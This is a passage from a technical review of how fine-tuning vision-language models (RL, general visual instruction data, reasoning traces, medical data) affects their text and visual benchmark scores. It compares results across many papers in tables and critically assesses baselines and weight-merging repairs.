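All five beat the base model on MathVista and fell below it on MMMU, CharXiv and VQA-RAD. Zha and colleagues attribute such losses to subjects that are rare in the RL data. This rarity probably explains part of MM-Eureka's 34-point drop on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, although its training combined SFT with RL. Vision-G1 isolates the effect of RL better because it was trained with GRPO directly from the base model. Its training set included charts and medical images, yet it still lost 8.0 points on CharXiv and 2.4 on VQA-RAD. Some of these losses may come from the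 form of the answers, since the scoring compares their text with the reference after only light clean-up.

The MMMU losses also depend on which baseline score is used. Zha and colleagues give the untrained 7B model a score of 58.6%, but Zhang and colleagues measured 51.3% and the Vision-SR1 paper reports 33.5%. Vision-G1's score of 53.4% would be a small gain over 51.3% and a large one over 33.5%. The papers use different prompts and scoring, so these comparisons between them aren't valid, but the baselines differ by much more than the losses in question.

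The choice of new tasks may also have made RL look safer than it is. *RL Forgets!* tests VLMs on a series of recent tasks, chosen partly because the base model was unfamiliar with them, and finds that RL still causes catastrophic forgetting. In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting with on-policy RL, but only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

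## General visual instruction data: losses in text and visual reasoning

Models can lose points after training on narrow targets such as counting, bird names and jigsaw puzzles, but also after training on broad collections of questions, captions and conversations about images. The oldest example of the broad kind is the training that turns a text-only language model into a VLM.

### Text reasoning after visual training

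To make LLaVA, developers connect a vision encoder to a finished language model and fine-tune the combination on general image instructions. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured what this does to the language model. They took the backbones out of three LLaVA models and ran them on eight text-only tests, exactly as they ran the original language models. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, made a similar comparison that included the stronger Llama 3. These are accuracies in per cent, before and after visual training:

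| Language model | Measured by | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Ratzlaff and colleagues | 20.1 → 16.8 | 59.9 → 69.6 |
| Mistral | Ratzlaff and colleagues | 39.5 → 32.8 | 66.8 → 72.2 |
| Mistral | Yu and Ananiadou | 40.0 → 34.0 | 66.4 → 73.6 |
| Llama 3 | Yu and Ananiadou | 75.6 → 55.2 | 75.0 → 73.0 |

(The Vicuna row is for LLaVA-1.6. The older LLaVA-1.5 scored almost the same on GSM8K.)

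Mathematics scores fell in every case, and the model with the highest initial score lost the most. Llama 3 also dropped from 52.0% to 42.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and its average over seven text tests fell from 62.9% to 57.1%. GSM8K accounts for half of that fall. Mistral's average fell by only 1.5 points, because its gain on CommonsenseQA offset its loss in mathematics.

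Both groups put eight worked examples in each GSM8K prompt. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the models lost points simply because they didn't write out their working.

The gain on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is harder to explain. Ratzlaff and colleagues looked at 60 questions that a LLaVA model answered correctly and its original language model did not. They judged that a picture could convey the knowledge needed for 60% of them, such as where cars usually travel at high speed. But they didn't classify the questions on which the models did not improve, so we can't tell whether 60% is unusually high for this test. LLaVA's training data also includes multiple-choice questions, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain.

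### Why another group found little loss

Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, found a much milder effect. They applied the LLaVA-1.5 training to nine language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. On text tests, five models lost accuracy and four gained. The instruction-tuned models lost little or no accuracy on average. The researchers suggest this is because visual instructions resemble the text instructions these models had already seen.

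The evidence for that explanation comes from only two pairs of models. Pythia-1.4B lost 2.2 points without instruction tuning and gained 1.2 with it. But the base LLaMA 2 gained 1.8 points, while its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna, gained only 0.4.

Vicuna also shows how the two sets of results can fit together, because both groups tested it after the same LLaVA-1.5 training. Its average score rose slightly in one paper, and its GSM8K score fell by more than 3 points in the other. The first paper's average covers tests of science knowledge, pronouns and predicting the last word of a passage, but no mathematics. Across the nine models, accuracy on the last-word test, the only one that required the model to generate text, fell by 5.3 points on average, while scores on the other tests barely changed. A text check after visual training should therefore include some problems that need several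 written steps.

Model size may also matter. Srivastava and colleagues cite PaLM-E, a robot-control VLM from 2023. Its 12-billion-parameter version lost 87.3% of its text-generation performance, while its 562-billion-parameter version lost 3.9%.

They also tried a small change to the training loss. Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of the target token towards 1. "Soft targets" push it towards $1-\alpha$ and divide the remaining $\alpha$ equally among all other tokens in the vocabulary, so training pushes the model less towards extreme confidence. For the 160-million-parameter Pythia, this reduced the drop in text performance from 7.8 points to 2.8 and doubled the score on image questions, from 5.3% to 10.6%. Soft targets worked much less reliably when a 410-million-parameter model learned the image tasks one after another. After the visual-question stage, that model scored 0.16% on visual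 questions, compared with 44.2% under ordinary training, and it had also lost more text ability.

### Merging the old weights back in

Neither Ratzlaff and colleagues nor Yu and Ananiadou retrained the models to repair them. Like WiSE-FT, their methods combine the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \alpha\, m \odot \left(\theta_{\text{LM}} - \theta_{\text{VLM}}\right)$$

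This is Ratzlaff and colleagues' version. $\theta_{\text{LM}}$ stands for the original language model's weights and $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$ for the same weights after visual training. The mask $m$ selects the weights that changed most, and $\alpha$ sets how far they move back. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would move the model further from the original, but its results fit the formula above.)

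For the Mistral version of LLaVA, GSM8K accuracy rose from 32.8% to 40.0% at $\alpha = 0.05$, slightly above the original language model, and to 43.1% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Since at least 95% of every change was still in place at $\alpha = 0.05$, visual training can hardly have erased the ability to do arithmetic. It seems more likely that the changes interfered with an ability that was still there, and that reducing them slightly was enough to restore performance.

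Some image scores also rose. The score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, went from 40.6% to 66.3% at $\alpha = 0.05$, a twentieth of the way back to a language model never trained on images. That step is unlikely to have improved the model's visual ability so much. The model had probably been giving many answers in a form that the scorer rejected. Larger steps greatly reduced visual ability. At $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, fell from 55.1% to 14.1%.

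Yu and Ananiadou start from the original language model and add back part of what visual training changed. Their method, Neuron-Fusion, first looks for the neurons that changed most in total, using the score

$$C(i) = \sum_j \left|\Delta_{i,j}\right|$$

where $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change in weight $j$ of neuron $i$. The method then discards most of the individual weight changes and restores those in the selected neurons. The idea is that a few heavily changed neurons hold the new visual skill, while many tiny changes elsewhere disturb the old language skills.

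| Llama 3 backbone | Text average | Image average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 62.9 | 48.6 | 75.6 |
| After visual training | 57.1 | 64.8 | 55.2 |
| All changes scaled down | 61.4 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| TIES (keeps only the largest changes) | 62.4 | 62.2 | 70.8 |
| Neuron-Fusion | 62.0 | 63.5 | 70.8 |

The paper tests several versions of Neuron-Fusion, and the table shows the one with the best GSM8K score. It recovers about three quarters of the loss in mathematics but drops about a point on images. TIES, an older method, reaches the same GSM8K score, and simply scaling down every change gives almost as good an overall balance. So the results support merging more strongly than they support the idea about heavily changed neurons.

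For the image average in the first row of the table, Yu and Ananiadou combined the trained encoder and projector with the original language model. With Mistral, this hybrid scored 0.0% on ScienceQA. One of the wrong answers they print is the model's statement that it cannot see the image. An exact-match scorer gives that answer no credit, regardless of how much visual information reached the language model.

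### The "reasoning tax" on Qwen3-VL

The losses described so far are in text, but Ren, Yang and Wang (2026) report a loss in visual reasoning after general training in *Mitigating the Reasoning Tax in Vision-Language Fine-Tuning with Input-Adaptive Depth Aggregation*. (This is a different Ren from the one who wrote *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*.) They trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a finished VLM, with rank-16 LoRA on LLaVA-Instruct-Mix, a general set of 259,000 image instructions. Training lasted one epoch, or 16,198 steps of 16 examples each, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

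The last two columns of the table show results for two versions of a module added to repair the loss. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Base model | LoRA | LoRA + fixed module | LoRA + adaptive module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 34.2 | 31.3 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| MathVista | 48.0 | 42.6 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| ScienceQA | 82.9 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| MMStar | 45.4 | 44.8 | 48.4 | 51.2 |
| AI2D | 76.0 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
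| **Reasoning average** | **57.3** | **52.2** | **58.7** | **61.7** |
| MME | 82.3 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| POPE | 89.3 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 66.4 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| ChartQA | 79.6 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| TextVQA | 80.2 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| OCRBench | 43.1 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 61.6 |
| **Perception average** | **73.5** | **72.0** | **71.4** | **75.3** |

In Ren and colleagues' results, LoRA training mostly made the model worse at both perception and reasoning, with the larger loss in reasoning. The reasoning average fell by 5.1 points. Five of the six perception scores also fell, and only MME, a broad test of perception and simple reasoning, improved. Ren and colleagues call the drop in reasoning a "reasoning tax", meaning that the model loses reasoning ability in exchange for better perception, but these results don't show that exchange.

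The size of the drop is a little surprising. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ImageNet questions with LoRA, using a learning rate five times as high and about five times as many steps, yet the average on MMMU and VMCBench fell by only 3.0 points. Their training data was far narrower, but its answers had the same form as the test answers.

The quality of the data may be part of the reason. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team had already fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million carefully filtered examples, a third of them text-only, and had trained its small models to imitate larger ones. Training such a model on another 259,000 examples from an older public collection could easily teach it to respond in worse ways than it already did. More SFT doesn't have to lower the model's reasoning scores. In *MMFineReason*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the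 same model's average on 14 tests from 53.9% to 63.1% by fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning.

### Reaching back to earlier layers

Ren and colleagues have a different explanation. They suppose that the early layers of a VLM represent simple visual patterns and the later layers represent more abstract ideas, and that fine-tuning makes it harder for later layers to use information from earlier ones.

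To test this, they divided the backbone's 28 layers into four blocks of seven. At the end of each block, the new module looks up the saved internal vectors from the earlier block boundaries, combines them by attention into a single vector $r_k$, and adds it to the current state $h$ at every position:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sigma(\gamma_k)\, r_k$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the trainable parameter $\gamma_k$ into a gate between 0 and 1. In the fixed version, the lookup query is the same for every input. The adaptive version, called IADA, computes a query from the average of the current vectors, separately for image and text positions. It adds only about 140,000 trainable parameters, which are trained at a learning rate of 10⁻³, fifty times that of LoRA.

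(The paper says that $\gamma_k$ starts near zero so that the module initially changes almost nothing. But $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so a gate set up that way would start half open.)

Both versions of the module raised the average reasoning score above the base model's. The fixed module is the cleaner test of the idea, and it returned the ScienceQA score almost exactly to the base model's level. The adaptive module scored higher still, but nearly all of its gain in perception came from OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. Without OCRBench, the perception average is 79.6% for the base model, 77.9% after LoRA and 78.0% with the adaptive module.

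### Does the repair identify the cause?

A treatment can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it, and several of the results fit the explanation badly.

One problem is that the adaptive module helped little at a higher LoRA rank. At rank 32, LoRA alone lowered the reasoning average by only 2.5 points, to 54.8%, and adding the module raised it to just 55.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a larger LoRA can learn to reach earlier information by itself, so the module has less to add. But then LoRA alone at rank 32 should score about as well as LoRA with the module at rank 16, which scored 61.7%. It is also odd that the module works so much worse with a larger LoRA.

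Chance could explain some of this. The paper doesn't repeat its runs with different random seeds, and the scores varied irregularly with the module's internal size. With sizes 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256, the reasoning average was 59.0%, 56.1%, 61.7%, 60.2% and 61.5%. There is no obvious reason for size 8 to do worse than both 4 and 16, so differences of 3 to 5 points between single runs may be due to chance, and the original loss was 5.1 points. However, every version of the module at LoRA rank 16 scored at least 55.6%, so either the module helps or the single LoRA run used for comparison was unusually poor.

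The residual stream already carries the sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, so later layers can still access it without the module. The module adds the same vector to every text position, which is a good way to change the model's general manner of answering but poorly suited to passing on a detail such as the height of one bar in a chart. The module could be correcting a shared shift like the one that hid old facts in Palit and colleagues' model, though Ren and colleagues did not look for one.

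With the module, the model scored 4.4 points above the base model's 57.3%, and on MMMU it scored 10.2 points above the base model, so the module must have done more than restore lost access. A useful control would be a module of the same size and learning rate that reads only the current layer. If that worked equally well, earlier layers would contribute little to the repair.

### A starting score 19 points too low

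Comparing the base model's scores with published ones suggests the most likely candidate for that "something else". The Qwen Team reports an MMMU score of 53.4% for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, whereas Ren and colleagues measured 34.2%. Lin and colleagues also give 53.4%, but they probably copied the Qwen Team's figures, since their base-model scores match to the decimal on all 13 tests that both report.

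The table lists the seven tests that appear in both the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* and the experiments with the adaptive module. The last column compares LoRA plus the module with the base model as Ren and colleagues measured it.

| Test | Published base score | Base score in Ren and colleagues | Change with module (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 53.4 | 34.2 | +10.2 |
| MathVista | 61.3 | 48.0 | +6.0 |
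| MMStar | 58.3 | 45.4 | +5.8 |
| OCRBench | 85.8 | 43.1 | +18.5 |
| AI2D | 76.9 | 76.0 | −0.7 |
| ChartQA | 79.1 | 79.6 | −1.7 |
| RealWorldQA | 63.9 | 66.4 | −2.5 |

The module appears to make the model better than it was before any fine-tuning on the four tests where the starting score was far too low. On the three tests where the starting score was about right, the model ended slightly below that score. The repaired model's scores on the first four tests, including 44.4% on MMMU and 61.6% on OCRBench, are also still well below the published ones.

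We would expect this pattern if the prompts or scoring software caused many of the base model's answers to be rejected for their format, and training with the module happened to put more of them in an acceptable format. Seven tests are too few to prove this, and the same pattern could arise if the module really helped most on the hardest tests. Reading a hundred of the base model's MMMU answers would probably show which explanation is right.

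But the low baseline doesn't account for the original loss. LoRA training lowered the score by 5.8 points on AI2D, where the starting score agrees with the published one, and by 10.8 points on ScienceQA, where the starting score was 4.5 points below the figure Lin and colleagues report. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the drops may reflect a change in answer format or worse reasoning. I think the safest reading is that general training lowered this model's scores and the module raised them again, both for reasons that are still unknown.

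### When the model stops following instructions

Training on general image data can also make a model worse at answering in the format the user asked for. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether this happens because the training instructions rarely specify a format. They built LLaVA-style models on Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and made two training sets from the same 5,000 photographs. In one set, each question came with a format instruction, such as writing only in lower case, and GPT-4 wrote an answer meant to follow it. The other set had the same questions without the format instructions, paired with ordinary answers.

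The test used only text. In one task, the model read a film review and had to output one word if the review was positive and another if it was negative. The two words were sometimes "positive" and "negative", sometimes meaningless, like "foo" and "bar", and sometimes swapped, so that the model had to label a positive review "negative". A model can't pass all three versions by relying on what the words usually mean.

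Shiono and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the answer's words that belong to the required label) with recall $R$ (the share of the label's words that appear in the answer):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the right output is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive.", the scorer drops "the" and the full stop, which leaves four words, one of them correct. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4. The word "positive" alone would have an F1 of 1. Putting the right label in a sentence therefore lowers F1 but not recall.

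Visual training lowered Llama 2's F1 with every training dataset used, including LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a standard general dataset without output-format instructions. But models trained with format instructions consistently scored higher than those trained without them. This was also true when written captions replaced the photographs and only the language model was trained, so the images weren't responsible for the difference.

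They then added the 5,000 format examples to LLaVA-Instruct-150K, where the examples made up about 3% of the mix. F1 rose for both backbones, but for different reasons. With Llama 3.1, recall barely changed, from 66.9% to 67.4%, so the model included the right label about as often as before and had mainly learned to leave out the rest of the sentence. With Llama 2, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the model also included the right label more often. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open questions about varied images, adding the examples lowered the Llama 2 model's score by 1 point and raised the Llama 3.1 model's by 3.6.

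That remedy takes little effort, and the examples don't seem to need to be free of errors. When Shiono and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, 17% of the answers broke the instruction they were supposed to illustrate. The test covers only choosing between two labels, so it doesn't show whether the remedy works for requests for longer answers, such as a table or an explanation of a set length.

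Fine-tuning can cause the opposite failure at least as easily, where the model gives only a label when the user wants a sentence. In *Decoupling Vision and Language*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained VILA-7B, another VLM, on sets of short answers and then asked it to justify its answers. Before training, the model gave a genuine explanation for 82.3% of the radiology questions in VQA-RAD. After LoRA training, it did so for 6.3%, although slightly more of its answers were correct. On a set of car photographs, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 94.2%, but the model almost entirely stopped giving explanations.

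Freezing the language backbone did not prevent the loss of explanations. When Wu and colleagues trained only the projector, explanations on VQA-RAD fell to 4.0%, lower than with LoRA. The backbone's weights had not changed, so the image vectors must have caused the shorter answers. Restoring the original projector would completely undo this effect, but it would also remove whatever the model had learned about radiology.

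## Training on written-out reasoning: when it lowers reasoning scores and when it raises them

If training on short answers teaches a model to stop explaining itself, an obvious remedy is to train it on answers that include a reasoning trace, the written-out steps before the answer. In the jigsaw experiments, training on GPT-4o's traces usually did less damage than training on answers alone, but more than training on traces the model wrote itself. All of these traces dealt with one kind of puzzle. Other groups have trained VLMs on traces for many kinds of question, with results ranging from a loss of 8.5 points on mathematics tests to a gain of nearly 10 points on a broader set of tests.

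### The same questions with two styles of trace

In *WeThink*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built about 120,000 questions on pictures from 18 datasets, including photographs, charts, documents and diagrams. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, wrote the traces using descriptions of the pictures by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These traces were long and repetitive, so the group made a second version in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B, given the picture and the final answer, rewrote each trace more concisely.

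They fully fine-tuned two models for one epoch on each version and tested them on six sets of visual mathematics and logic problems. Scores are percentages.

| Model and traces | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | DynaMath | WeMath | LogicVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-VL-7B**, base | 61.8 | 19.0 | 25.6 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 34.7 | 28.9 |
| Raw traces | 56.6 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 35.8 | 28.2 |
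| Refined traces | 59.5 | 20.3 | 32.9 | 15.2 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 32.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B**, base | 69.1 | 25.9 | 41.1 | 20.8 | 35.6 | 48.5 | 40.2 |
| Raw traces | 61.4 | 19.7 | 31.5 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 34.2 | 31.7 |
| Refined traces | 63.9 | 24.0 | 40.6 | 19.0 | 32.4 | 40.0 | 36.7 |

The data helps the weaker model only when the traces are refined, a condition the paper's summary leaves out. Rewriting the traces while keeping the same questions removed more than half of the stronger model's drop in score. Training on refined traces also narrowed the gap between the two models' averages from 11.3 points to 4.3, possibly because SFT pulls a model towards the quality of its examples. That would help a model that starts below that level and harm one that starts above it.

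Some of the loss may come from the test settings. Yang and colleagues limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, which may be too few for R1's long-winded style, and they don't report how many answers reached that limit.

The questions themselves seem to have been harmless. When the group trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them with reinforcement learning instead, its average rose to 44.1%, and its average on eight general tests rose from 70.6% to 71.8%.

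### Text-only mathematics and a clipped loss

Good reasoning traces about images are scarce, but text-only ones are plentiful. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained only the language backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for ten epochs, on long solutions to text-only mathematics problems. It compared ordinary SFT with its own version, PSFT.

| Test | Base | SFT | PSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (text mathematics) | 1.9 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
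| MATH-500 (text mathematics) | 65.7 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| Geometry3K (with images) | 29.3 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| MathVerse (with images) | 37.0 | 38.8 | 38.3 |
| MMMU (with images) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| MMMU-Pro (with images) | 29.6 | 23.6 | 27.6 |
| MMLU (text knowledge) | 63.1 | 45.4 | 62.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (text knowledge) | 47.9 | 40.7 | 50.6 |

Ordinary SFT raised scores on mathematics, with and without images, but lowered them on broader subjects. The loss on MMMU is only about ten questions out of 900, but the losses on MMMU-Pro and the two text tests are much larger. After SFT, the model scored only 5 points higher on MMLU than on MMLU-Pro, which is odd because MMLU has easier questions and four options instead of up to ten. Unfinished or unreadable answers could explain this small gap better than lost knowledge.

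PSFT borrows its objective from reinforcement learning. For each token $y_t$ in a training answer, it compares the current model with a recent copy of itself:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}, \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\right)\right]$$

Both probabilities depend on the question and the preceding tokens. Training maximises $J$, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.28, and its gradient is

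$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_t\left[r_t\,\mathbb{1}(r_t \le 1+\epsilon)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\right]$$

Just after a new copy is made, every ratio is 1 and the gradient equals that of ordinary SFT. Once a token becomes 28% more probable than it was in the copy, it stops contributing to the gradient until the next copy. If this limit held exactly, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 would take about 18 copies. In a text model, the tokens that most often reached the limit were words like "wait" and "alternatively", typical of long traces. The limit therefore seems to slow the adoption of a new style of written reasoning.

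PSFT kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and the MMLU score, though it still lost 2 points on MMMU-Pro. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because SFT used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and PSFT used 10⁻⁶. In the text-only experiments, lowering SFT's learning rate recovered most of the lost instruction-following, but the paper doesn't include a similar run for the VLM.

Some evidence from text models suggests that the loss function itself matters. Without clipping, PSFT's gradients became unstable and its scores fluctuated. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) kept more of its models' earlier abilities by giving little weight to very improbable tokens, with the same training settings for every method.

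### Traces from the same model family

In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) got a much more favourable result. They trained four Qwen models for three epochs on about 50,000 reasoning traces covering geometry, charts, tables and school science. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B generated the traces, and the researchers filtered them by rejection sampling, which normally means keeping only those that reach the right answer.

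The table shows average scores before and after SFT, in per cent. The other visual tests cover everyday scenes, hallucination and general questions. The last column leaves out one of these tests, MMVet-Hard.

| Base model | Four mathematics tests | Five other visual tests | Without MMVet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 → 33.0 | | |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 → 47.7 | 64.5 → 66.4 | 70.2 → 68.5 |
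| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 → 49.6 | 63.5 → 65.0 | 68.3 → 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 → 53.6 | 69.3 → 67.4 | 72.6 → 70.3 |

Mathematics scores improved in all four models. Formatting problems probably did not lower the baseline scores, because a separate language model extracted the base models' answers from whatever they wrote.

Among the other visual tests, the two weaker models gained 16.4 and 10.3 points on MMVet-Hard, which has open-ended questions graded with partial credit. But on the remaining four tests, all three models lost a little on average, and their RealWorldQA scores fell by between 4.3 and 7.3 points. Yu and colleagues suspected that the models were overthinking simple questions, but removing the instruction to reason made little difference.

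SFT raised scores on text-only tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. Yu and colleagues think their models kept their abilities because the traces came from the same model family, much like the on-policy data in the jigsaw experiments. To test this, they trained on traces from another collection, Eureka-Distill, and saw larger drops on three general visual tests. That fits their explanation, but they don't report matching the two collections by questions or size, so the collections may differ in more than the source of their traces.

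### Sets of a million traces and more

*MMFineReason*, by Lin and colleagues, uses a far larger training set of about 1.8 million examples. Mathematics makes up 79.4% of it, science 13.8%, and puzzles and games 4.6%. The reasoning traces come from Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, a much larger model from the same family as the models being trained. The group discarded about a fifth of the traces because their final answers did not match the reference answers.

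SFT on this set raised the average over 14 tests from 63.5% to 73.2% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 67.6% to 75.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Lin and colleagues also trained the 8B model on two other large sets of traces, MMR1 and HoneyBee:

| Training set for Qwen3-VL-8B | Examples | 14 tests | MMMU | MathVision | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 67.6 | 69.6 | 53.9 | 71.5 |
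| HoneyBee | 2.5 million | 65.1 | 63.1 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| MMR1 | 1.6 million | 67.4 | 62.8 | 48.4 | 71.0 |
| MMFineReason | 1.8 million | 75.0 | 71.3 | 67.6 | 74.1 |

The base scores probably come from the Qwen Team, as they did for the 2B model, so a gain of a point or two could come from different software. The differences between the three trained models are more reliable. A model can evidently get worse at mathematics after training on 2.5 million traces. About 72% of MMFineReason's questions come from MMR1, so its advantage over MMR1 is probably due in large part to the new traces and the filtering.

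According to the paper, the gains extended to charts and everyday scenes, both of which it says are rare in the training data. That is doubtful for charts, because mathematical plots and charts make up 19% of the set's diagrams. It is better supported for the everyday scenes in RealWorldQA, since fewer than 2% of the training images are natural photographs or similar.

In *Long Grounded Thoughts*, Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided mathematics and wrote roughly a million multiple-choice questions about objects in photographs. For most questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B began the reasoning trace and a text-only reasoning model continued it using a written description of the image. A quarter of the questions combined several simpler ones, and larger models wrote the traces for those.

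SFT on this data raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 75.4% to 79.1% on V\*, a test of finding small details, and from 74.5% to 80.6% on CV-Bench, a test of spatial relations. The model lost between 1.0 and 2.4 points on three other visual tests. The most surprising gain was on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, where its score rose from 47.2% to 50.8% even though every training question was about a picture.

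The abstract also reports a gain of 8.8 points on questions about a simulated household robot's surroundings, but no single model achieved both gains. SFT alone added only 0.7 points on the robot questions. The 8.8-point gain came after further preference training (DPO), which brought MMLU-Pro back down to 47.1%. Reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the robot score to 39.1%, compared with 47.6% for the base model.

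### Which differences between the studies matter

Four of the studies trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their results are comparable. The scores are percentages for ordinary SFT. Starting scores on the same test differ by at most 2.3 points between studies.

| Study | Examples | Who wrote the traces | Learning rate | MathVista | RealWorldQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, raw | 120,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | Not given | 69.1 → 61.4 | | |
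| Yang and colleagues, refined | 120,000 | DeepSeek-R1, then Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Not given | 69.1 → 63.9 | | |
| *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Not given | DeepSeek-R1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 66.8 → 68.0 | | 47.9 → 40.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | 50,000 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | 10⁻⁵ | 67.7 → 71.8 | 68.8 → 64.4 | Rose |
| Acuna and colleagues | 1,000,000 | Qwen2.5-VL and reasoning models | 8 × 10⁻⁶, later halved | | 67.8 → 65.5 | 47.2 → 50.8 |

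The strength of the base model can't explain the disagreement, because the same model lost 5 points on MathVista in one study and gained 4 in another. Its effect isn't consistent within studies either. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the weakest model gained least in mathematics, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which is stronger than any of their models, gained a lot from MMFineReason. The result may depend on how good the traces are compared with what the model can already do, but no study varied trace quality and model strength independently across several levels.

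The evidence is cleanest for the effect of who wrote the traces, because two groups kept the questions fixed and changed only the traces. In *WeThink*, the stronger model scored 5 points higher when trained on refined traces than on raw ones. Acuna and colleagues compared three kinds of answer on 750,000 questions. Training on long traces, which a VLM began and a reasoning model extended, worked best. Training on short traces from the VLM alone worked worse than training on answers with no reasoning.

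The shorter traces gave better results in the first comparison and the longer ones did in the second, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Traces from a model's own family aren't always good for it either, since the short traces in the second comparison also came from Qwen2.5-VL. In both comparisons, the better traces combined the work of a model that saw the picture with that of a strong reasoning model. This may be a coincidence, because neither group tested the combination against a single model that could do both.

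Acuna and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of variety in the training questions. LongPerceptualThoughts, an earlier dataset with the same two-step recipe for reasoning traces, drew its questions from image descriptions alone, so they were often about the same prominent objects. Acuna and colleagues added the positions and names of detected objects, which made the questions more diverse. At a comparable scale, average accuracy on four visual tests was 71.6% with the new questions and 68.2% with the old ones. These tests are close to the training topic, though, so they don't show whether variety protects unrelated skills.

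Lin and colleagues trained on parts of their collection separately. Training on BMMR, which spans more than 300 academic disciplines, led to a score of 72.9% on reasoning tests, compared with 67.7% for a larger set of questions about games. But the tests are mostly mathematics and science, which favours BMMR regardless of how varied it is.

**Number of examples.** Yu and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 examples. In mathematics, SFT on 2,000 examples matched reinforcement learning on 20,000. SFT's gains levelled off or slightly reversed at 10,000 to 20,000 examples. They trained for more epochs on the smaller sets, and the runs with 10,000 and 20,000 examples had the same number of updates, about 470. In *MMFineReason*, training on 123,000 examples gave an average score of 73.3%, compared with 75.0% for the full set. Those examples were the questions that a 4-billion-parameter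 model had failed in all four attempts, so the result reflects their difficulty as well as their number. On MMLU-Pro, training on the 30,000 examples of LongPerceptualThoughts gave almost the same score as training on the million from Acuna and colleagues, about 50.8%.

None of these comparisons measures general visual scores at different numbers of examples, so they can't show whether a small set of traces harms other skills less than a large one. The studies also differ in their training settings, which makes their results harder to compare. Among those that list their settings, the study with the largest drop in text knowledge also used the highest learning rate and the most epochs.

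## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

Several teams have fine-tuned public VLMs on medical data and released the resulting models. Other researchers can therefore compare a medical model with its base model, although the teams did not design the training for this comparison.

Fine-tuning could also make a medical model worse at difficult medical questions while its scores on the usual medical tests go up, a problem that rarely came up in the earlier cases. This would matter to a hospital, even one that doesn't mind if its radiology model gets worse at counting objects in photographs.

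### Gains on familiar questions

In *Infi-Med*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 150,000 examples. A third of these were general instructions meant to limit forgetting. The medical examples included questions from the first four datasets in this table. Scores are percentages.

| Test | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 61.0 → 74.5 | 69.7 → 77.3 |
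| SLAKE (radiology) | 65.6 → 85.1 | 62.3 → 87.0 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 64.5 → 85.4 | 59.4 → 90.5 |
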